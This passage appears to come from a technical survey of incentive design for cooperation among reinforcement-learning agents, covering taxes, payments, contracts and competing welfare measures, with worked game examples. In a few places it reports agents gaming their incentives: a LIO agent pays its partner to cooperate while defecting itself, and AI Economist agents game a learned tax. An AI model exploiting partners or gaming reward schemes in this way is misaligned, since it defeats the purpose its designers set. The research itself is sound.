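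The planner is itself a reinforcement learner that maximises the sum of the agents' rewards. A penalty discourages it from paying out more or less than it collects.

The researchers tested the method in Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while enough others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or making a futile move. The best total is 10 − 1 = 9 for two agents, and 8 for three agents if two have to pull. Selfish agents stay where they are or wait at the door for another agent to pull. With the tax planner, the agents quickly learned to reach the best total in a single step.

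In two-player Clean Up, the agents came close to the best achievable total. The planner was also effective with five agents on a larger map. In one recorded episode on that map, it paid a full-time cleaner, heavily taxed two full-time harvesters, and paid and taxed two agents that alternated between cleaning and harvesting.

The theory behind these results is weaker. Hua and colleagues prove that the learned tax matches the ideal one only if the agents' influence on each other is ignored, and that influence creates the dilemma. They also define an agent's externality as the welfare the *group* loses when that agent departs from the optimum. In the gift game, this is 2 instead of 3, because the defector's gain of 1 is subtracted from its partner's loss of 3. A tax set this way can be too low to deter defection. If a gift is worth 1.5, a defector gains 1 and the group loses 0.5, so the defector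 still gains after a tax of 0.5. The printed formula also adds the tax to the defector's reward, which must be a sign error. The experiments avoid the problem of low taxes because the planner finds its tax rates by trial and error.

### Agents that pay each other

If there is no central planner, the agents can try to pay each other. The simplest scheme, called gifting, gives each agent an extra action that transfers some of its reward to another agent. But an agent can reward a helpful action only after it has happened. Paying then lowers the giver's reward and changes nothing in the current game, so a selfish agent won't pay, and its partner has no reason to expect payment.

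A payment can pay off later, by changing what the recipient learns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning misses this benefit. It maximises the return within one episode, while the recipient's behaviour changes only over many later episodes. Their method, LIO, therefore gives each agent a separate network that decides how much to pay the others for what they do. The network learns in four steps:

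1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its task reward plus any payments from others.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase this sum.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments in the direction that would have raised its own task reward in the second episode, minus the cost of the payments in the first.

This is a form of opponent shaping, but the agent influences its partner through payments instead of through its moves in the game.

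In the gift game, suppose player 1 pays $x$ for each gift it receives, and player 2 gives with probability $q$. The payment changes the slope of player 2's reward with respect to $q$ from −1 to $x - 1$. After an update with step size $\beta$, player 2 gives with probability $q + \beta(x-1)$. Raising $x$ by one unit brings player 1 an extra $3\beta$ in the next episode and costs it $q$ in this one. With a step size of 0.1, the benefit is 0.3, so if player 1 weighted the benefit and cost equally, it would cut its payments once player 2 gave more than 30% of the time. The method counts the effect of only one update, so it misses most of the benefit. Yang and colleagues can give the cost less weight, but they list as an open problem how to keep the cost from driving payments to zero before they take effect.

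LIO agents nevertheless did well in the experiments. Yang and colleagues proved that an idealised version of LIO leads two agents to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents they trained came close to this result. In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 for groups of two and 8 for groups of three. Agents with ordinary gifting actions sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. In two-player Clean Up, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

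The payments can also be one-sided. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. Their joint reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. The recipient could not refuse the payments, and the researchers warn that agents could use payments to exploit others.

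In the earlier Clean Up experiments, agents faced a fixed direction, so they could clean only at the river. When Hua and colleagues let the agents turn, LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour. Its success may therefore depend on how easily agents can find the useful action.

### When rewards change

The right payment depends on the size of the task rewards, which may change after training. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested LIO in a prisoner's dilemma in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. They found that agents cooperated under the original payoffs but much less when all payoffs were rescaled, although the dilemma was otherwise the same.

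Fixed payments have the same weakness. In one scheme, cooperating agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount $x$. By Altmann and colleagues' formula, the scheme secures cooperation if $x$ is at least $P - S$ and at least $(T - R)/3$. In the gift game, these are 1 and 1/3, so a token worth 1 is just enough, but it must be worth 10 if all rewards grow tenfold.

Their alternative, DRIVE, uses differences between rewards. An agent whose last step went at least as well as expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest reply it sent.

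Suppose player 1 defects in the gift game and gets 4, while player 2 cooperates and gets 0. Player 2's recent average is also 0. Player 2 replies with 0 − 4 = −4. Player 1's training reward becomes 4 − 4 = 0 and player 2's becomes 0 + 4 = 4, so the players swap rewards. If both cooperate, the differences are zero and each keeps 3. Cooperation is now dominant, and it remains so if all rewards are multiplied by ten or increased by the same amount.

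In sequential social dilemmas with changing rewards, DRIVE maintained cooperation better than the earlier methods, but the changes affected all agents in the same way. If only player 2's rewards grew tenfold, mutual cooperation would give player 1 a reward of 3 and player 2 a reward of 30, and DRIVE would penalise player 2 as if it were exploiting player 1. The method also relies on agents to report their rewards truthfully.

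### Binding contracts

Gifting fails in a single game because nobody can commit to paying. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts that let agents commit. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between the agents depending on the state and their actions. If everyone accepts, the transfers become a binding part of the rewards, though agents can still take any action. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game.

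In the gift game, the contract could say that a defector pays 1.5 to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. Both players accept the contract because they expect 3 each with it and 1 each without it. Once they cooperate, neither pays the other.

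Christoffersen and colleagues proved that with such contracts, selfish agents reach the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state, even one that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening to leave the river dirty under a contract that makes cleaning profitable.

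The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents accept a contract only if they get at least what they would get without one. The proposer can keep everything above that, so it does best with a contract that makes the total as large as possible. In the gift game, a contract can raise the total from 2 to 6, and the other player gets 1 without one. The proposer can therefore demand a signing fee of 2 on top of the fine for defecting, which leaves its partner with 1 and gives the proposer 5, including the entire gain from the contract.

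The theorem requires several strong assumptions:

- All agents observe the full state, and the contract can depend on everyone's actions, or on later states that reveal who deviated.
- Contracts can specify any transfers, up to a very high limit.
- A single agent makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If two or more can propose, the outcome may not be optimal, because an agent may use one contract to improve its position for the next.
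- Nobody can break an accepted contract.

Limiting the transfers would make the division fairer, but the total might fall.

In the experiments, two, four or eight agents learned with PPO in five games. The researchers wrote the contracts in advance, except for one number that the agents negotiated. In Clean Up, this was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, and in Harvest it was a fine of up to 10 for picking an apple with few other apples nearby. Contracts solved the prisoner's dilemma for all group sizes, while gifting did no better than selfish training.

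Ordinary training often failed in Clean Up with four or eight agents, because the proposer settled on a contract before the others had learned how to respond to it. The researchers therefore split training into two phases. The agents first practised under random contracts, then stopped learning how to play and learned only which contracts to propose and accept. In the three longer games, agents trained this way almost always matched or exceeded the total reward of a central controller trained to maximise that total. In two-player Harvest, selfish agents did best, since the orchard was large enough for both.

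In one of the games, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. Letting the ambulance pass leaves the cars worse off, so they would never promise to do it for free, but a contract allows the ambulance to pay them.

These results show that agents can learn to agree on the right price once someone has identified what to pay for, but not that they could identify the harmful behaviour themselves. Agreement was also easier to reach than in the theory, because only two randomly chosen agents had to consent at a time during the second phase.

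### Counting the cost

So far, payments have only moved reward between agents or changed a number used in training. An institution that pays real rewards also has to subtract whatever gets lost on the way. Suppose each unit it spends raises a cooperator's payoff by $a$. In a large population playing the gift game, a cooperator earns about 1 less than a defector, so the reward must cost the institution at least $1/a$ per cooperator. Each cooperator adds 2 to the total, minus the loss of $1-a$ per unit spent:

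| Received per unit spent ($a$) | Spending per cooperator | Net gain per cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0 |

If less than a third of the money reaches the agents, the institution does better by accepting defection. Even when rewards are worthwhile, more cooperation can mean less welfare. Suppose half of the money is lost, a reward costing 2.1 makes 95 of 100 agents cooperate, and one costing 2.6 makes all of them cooperate. The net gain is about 90 with the smaller reward and 70 with the larger one, because the institution has to pay the increase to every agent.

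Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, found similar conflicts in simulations of 10,000 agents on a grid, where agents copied successful neighbours. Among settings that led to at least 90% cooperation, the reward that gave the highest welfare after subtracting spending was often not the one that cost the institution least. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an outside budget pays for the rewards and that the institution knows how many agents cooperate.

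*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that when agents strongly favour successful strategies, the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that just offsets the cost of cooperating. Punishment did worse, and the best amount was often zero. The paper's example of a case where it was not zero used a game in which the benefit of cooperation was 25 times its cost.

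The welfare measure partly explains these results. It totals welfare only over the time when the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so it grows with the length of the transition and leaves out the welfare of a population that has become fully cooperative. The transition takes longest when both strategies earn about the same, which is also where the best reward was found.

The measure also favours rewards over punishments. Once everyone cooperates, rewards have to continue, while punishments cost nothing because there is nobody to punish. Learning agents still explore, however, so they sometimes defect by accident. Suppose this happens 5% of the time in the gift game, and each incentive costs 1.25 and changes the target's payoff by 1. Each reward then wastes 0.25, and 95% of agents receive one, so the average waste is about 0.24 per agent per round. Each punishment wastes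 2.25, the 1.25 spent plus the 1 the target loses, but only 5% of agents receive one, so the average is about 0.11. Punishment wastes less here, but it would waste more than rewards if agents defected more than 10% of the time.

### Who pays, and what if the estimate is wrong?

When one designer trains all the agents, a tax can be a term in the training reward. If the agents belong to different owners, each owner can delete that term. The tax then has to be real, and somebody must observe the agents' behaviour and collect the money. Even when the payments exist only in training, the methods require a lot of information. The tax planner observes every state and action, and LIO agents need information about what the others observe, what they do and how they learn.

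The source of the money also affects the incentive. If the two players of the gift game share the cost of all payments equally, a player that receives 3 for a gift also pays 1.50 of it. The payment then has to be above 2, instead of 1, to make cooperation dominant.

A wrong estimate of the external effect can do more harm than no payment at all. Suppose a gift still costs 1 but is worth only 0.5 to the recipient. Without payments, both players keep their unit and get 1 each, which is the best outcome. A designer who believes that gifts are worth 3 pays 3 for each and splits the cost equally between the players:

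| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0 |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 0, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Giving is now dominant, so each player gets 0.5 instead of 1. The payment has created a prisoner's dilemma in which giving is the harmful choice. This mistake is easy to make in a complicated environment like InvestESG, whose default version turned out to be barely a dilemma.

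Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. Late in training, the harvester in Yang and colleagues' Clean Up experiment paid its partner for firing the cleaning beam even when the beam missed the waste. This did no harm because the partner had stopped missing by then, but a new partner could have earned payments without cleaning anything. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) warn in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* that even small errors in a reward can lead to unintended equilibria. They cite the AI Economist, a simulation in which a planner learned tax schedules while agents learned to work and trade. Some of the agents learned to game the tax.

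## Whose idea of welfare should the rewards serve?

Payments, contracts and shared rewards can steer agents towards an outcome, but somebody first has to decide which outcome is best. In the gift game this was easy, because the sum of rewards, the worst-off player's reward and the product of rewards are all highest when both players cooperate. In the following game, they are highest for three different plans. Two agents each choose plan A, B or C, and both get 0 unless they choose the same one:

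| Both choose | Rewards | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6, 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. A perfect optimiser would find A if it maximised the sum, B if it maximised the product and C if it maximised the worst-off agent's reward. No random mixture of the plans has a higher sum than A, a higher product than B or a higher minimum than C, so mixing them doesn't settle which of these measures to maximise.

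The choice also depends on what each agent gets if they fail to agree, which game theorists call the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over this point. If both get 0 without an agreement, it selects plan B. If player 2 could earn 2 on its own, its gains from A, B and C would be −1, 1 and 2, and the solution would be C. Player 2 would then refuse plan A, which gives it less than it could get alone. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that maximising the sum does not usually count as a bargaining solution for this reason.

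Another solution, named after Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. With a disagreement point of 0, both agents would get two thirds of their maximum by choosing A one time in six and B otherwise. Garrido-Merchán writes that choosing among such solutions "is choosing an axiom, not an optimiser", and that designers usually leave the disagreement point implicit.

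### Replacing the sum with proportional fairness

The sum counts an extra unit of reward the same whoever gets it. Moving from plan B to plan A raises the sum because player 1 gains 4 and player 2 loses only 2, although player 2 loses two thirds of its reward. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give the example of a healthy person who would have to donate a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They propose that agent $i$ should instead maximise

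$$\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return over the whole episode and $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to the others. If $\alpha$ is 1, all agents maximise the sum of the logarithms, which is highest where the product of returns is highest. This goal is called proportional fairness, because no move away from the best outcome brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Moving from B to A, for instance, raises player 1's reward by 67% and lowers player 2's by 67%.

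During training, the algorithm divides an action's effect on each agent by that agent's expected return. So under plan A, an extra unit for player 2 counts ten times as much as one for player 1.

Xu and colleagues also derived how much agents must care about each other to cooperate in a two-player dilemma. Against a cooperator, a player gets $(1+\alpha)\log R$ by cooperating and $\log T + \alpha \log S$ by defecting. If $T$ is greater than $R$, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when

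$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

The formula requires positive payoffs, but $S$ is 0 in the gift game. Adding 1 to every reward fixes this and gives a threshold of about 0.16, roughly half the weight of 1/3 that players need without logarithms. Adding 10 gives 0.28. The weight that players need to place on others therefore depends on the constant the designer adds.

The condition also covers only defection against a cooperator. With 1 added to every reward, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.76. For $\alpha$ between 0.16 and 0.76, the gift game is a stag hunt, much as it was with inequity aversion.

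Xu and colleagues tested the method in Clean Up with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps. With $\alpha = 1$, agents trained on the logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Agents trained on the plain sum collected about 40. Only two picked apples, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for equal shares, was close to 0.8.

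But 120 apples is also better than 40 by the sum, so the agents trained on the sum had failed to maximise it. The experiment is evidence about which reward is easier to learn from, not about which outcome is fairer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the others' apples obscured the effect of each agent's own actions, and that the logarithm reduces this problem. Agents with $\alpha = 0.7$ did best, and those with $\alpha = 1$ did worst in both apples and equality, which fits the earlier results for reward exchange in Clean Up.

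*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 follow-up by Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, supports this reading. It uses a family of welfare measures with one fairness parameter: 0 gives the sum of the agents' returns, 1 gives the sum of their logarithms, and very large values give the worst-off agent's return. The researchers proved that updates never lower the chosen measure in an idealised version of their algorithm. They also compared their agents with sum-maximising agents trained with a stronger algorithm than before. In Clean Up, the fair agents' advantage in apples was minimal, so the earlier threefold gap probably came mostly from the algorithm.

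Training became unstable when the fairness parameter was above 1. At 1.5, an agent with ten times another's return has about 1/32 of the other's weight. Progress then depends on the poorest agents, which may be poor because they have explored badly.

### The sum or fairness?

Defenders of the sum argue that it is impartial. Suppose you had to choose a plan before learning which of the two players you would be, with an equal chance of being either. You could expect 5.5 from plan A, 4.5 from B and 4 from C. The economist John Harsanyi defended maximising expected value from behind such a "veil of ignorance". The philosopher John Rawls, starting from a similar thought experiment, argued for making the worst-off person as well off as possible. They disagreed about whether someone behind the veil should accept a bad worst case in return for a better average.

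The sum requires rewards in comparable units, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) notes that it also lets a small group with very strong preferences outweigh everyone else. The Nash bargaining solution needs no comparable units. Unlike the plain product of rewards, it also doesn't depend on where zero is set, because it uses only gains over the disagreement point. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites Mandal and Gan's 2022 result that the product of returns is the only common fairness objective that satisfies all their natural axioms for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

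Which axioms count as natural is open to dispute. The Nash solution stays the same when an option that nobody chose is removed, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change. However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees that nobody loses when more resources become available, which the Nash solution does not.

Moore and colleagues asked people to choose the "best compromise" between three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would save one group $1 per medical visit and the other two $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum of savings, $203 against $153, but the equal one has the higher product. When the two measures disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product.

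The word "compromise" may have led them to look for an even split, and in this scenario the equal proposal also scores best on the worst-off measure. In earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues review, people preferred the highest sum to the best worst-off outcome. Many people may therefore want something between the two. The choice also matters less often than the worked examples suggest, since the sum and the product gave different answers in only about 17% of randomly generated scenarios.

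Equal rewards are not always fair. If agents have different roles or abilities, the same cooperative policy can earn them different rewards. *Fairness over Equality* points out that methods such as inequity aversion may then penalise an agent that is cooperating fully. It proposes measuring each agent's reward against that agent's own range, from defection to cooperation, before comparing agents.

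### When each agent has a reasonable but different aim

A single designer can pick one measure for all agents, but separate owners may pick different ones. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this with a repeated game in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
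|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other, so this is not a social dilemma. Bach gives the higher total payoff, while Stravinsky gives more to the player who is worse off. Choosing the concert by a coin toss that both can see gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product.

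Not every demand is reasonable in this sense. If a game had equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial measure would rank (1, 11) higher, because swapping the players turns it into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10).

The researchers used two methods that produce cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: LOLA, the opponent-shaping algorithm, and a form of tit-for-tat that learns a cooperative policy for a chosen welfare measure and a punishment for partners who depart from it. The table gives average rewards per round from an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. "Fairness" means the sum of rewards minus a penalty for inequality.

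| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both for the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both for fairness, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one for the sum and one for fairness | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents have no explicit welfare measure, but in Bach or Stravinsky, agents from different training runs settled on different habits: always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky, or taking turns. Agents do well with partners from their own run but badly with partners from another. In the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents still cooperated, because mutual cooperation is best by all the welfare measures.

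In a more complex version of the Coin Game, some tit-for-tat agents punished a partner that was following a different impartial measure of welfare, because they mistook it for a defector.

### Flexible agents and their price

Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. If its partner seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as defection rather than as disagreement about welfare. With this method, coordination in the concert game failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common.

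Flexibility has a price, which the draft illustrates with a simpler procedure. Both agents announce which measures they accept, and chance decides among those on both lists:

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by insisting on its preferred welfare measure if its partner is flexible, and by giving way if its partner insists. Owners deciding how flexible to make their agents are therefore playing Chicken, a game with greed but no fear. In a game where both players rank the outcomes the same way, flexibility would not disadvantage either player.

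More training cannot remove this trade-off. Going to Stravinsky is the best reply to a partner who always goes there, so player 1 cannot get more than 2 from a partner that insists on fairness. For the same reason, player 2 cannot get more than 1 from a partner that insists on the sum. If both agents insist, player 1 could get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, even with perfect communication. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy designed to exceed such limits against many kinds of partner is no longer in equilibrium, so others can exploit it.

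Later theory suggests that agents can avoid at least the worst failures. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* constructs strategies that limit the losses from failed bargaining without requiring the parties to agree on a fair solution. If the agents each choose the best strategy given their beliefs, they avoid outcomes worse for everyone than every efficient one, such as the zeros in the concert game. The result assumes that the agents know the game and each other's rewards, and it does not determine which efficient outcome they reach.

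Similar conflicts exist in more complex games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test for language models based on the board game Diplomacy, has equilibria in which all players disarm, although two of them want the same province. Language models may also lack a stable norm for cases where players value the outcome differently. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models avoided selfish play when their valuations were similar, but switched to it abruptly once their valuations differed widely.

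### Should the parties decide for themselves?

If no measure is neutral, designers could leave the choice to the agents' owners. The owners might agree on a measure before training, although Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become impractical as systems grow more complex. Owners who cannot talk to each other might still converge on an obvious choice, or focal point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as one.

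Bargaining lets each party refuse a deal, but it also favours the party with more bargaining power. Suppose two agents take turns proposing how to divide 1 unit, and the unit becomes worth a tenth less to each agent with every round of delay. In equilibrium, the agent that proposes first gets about 0.53. If the other agent is less patient and loses a fifth per round, the first proposer gets about 0.71. An owner can therefore gain an advantage by training its agent with a higher discount factor. As both agents become more patient at the same rate, the split approaches the Nash solution, which still favours the agent with the better fallback.

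The way an agent negotiates matters too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate their offers from probabilities, in the same trading game. People made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and the Bayesian agents rejected many. The study found that total gains can be similar despite such differences, so an owner cannot tell from the total whether their agent gives away too much.

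Bargaining also leaves out anyone who doesn't take part in it, such as the customers of the two sellers in the earlier pricing example.
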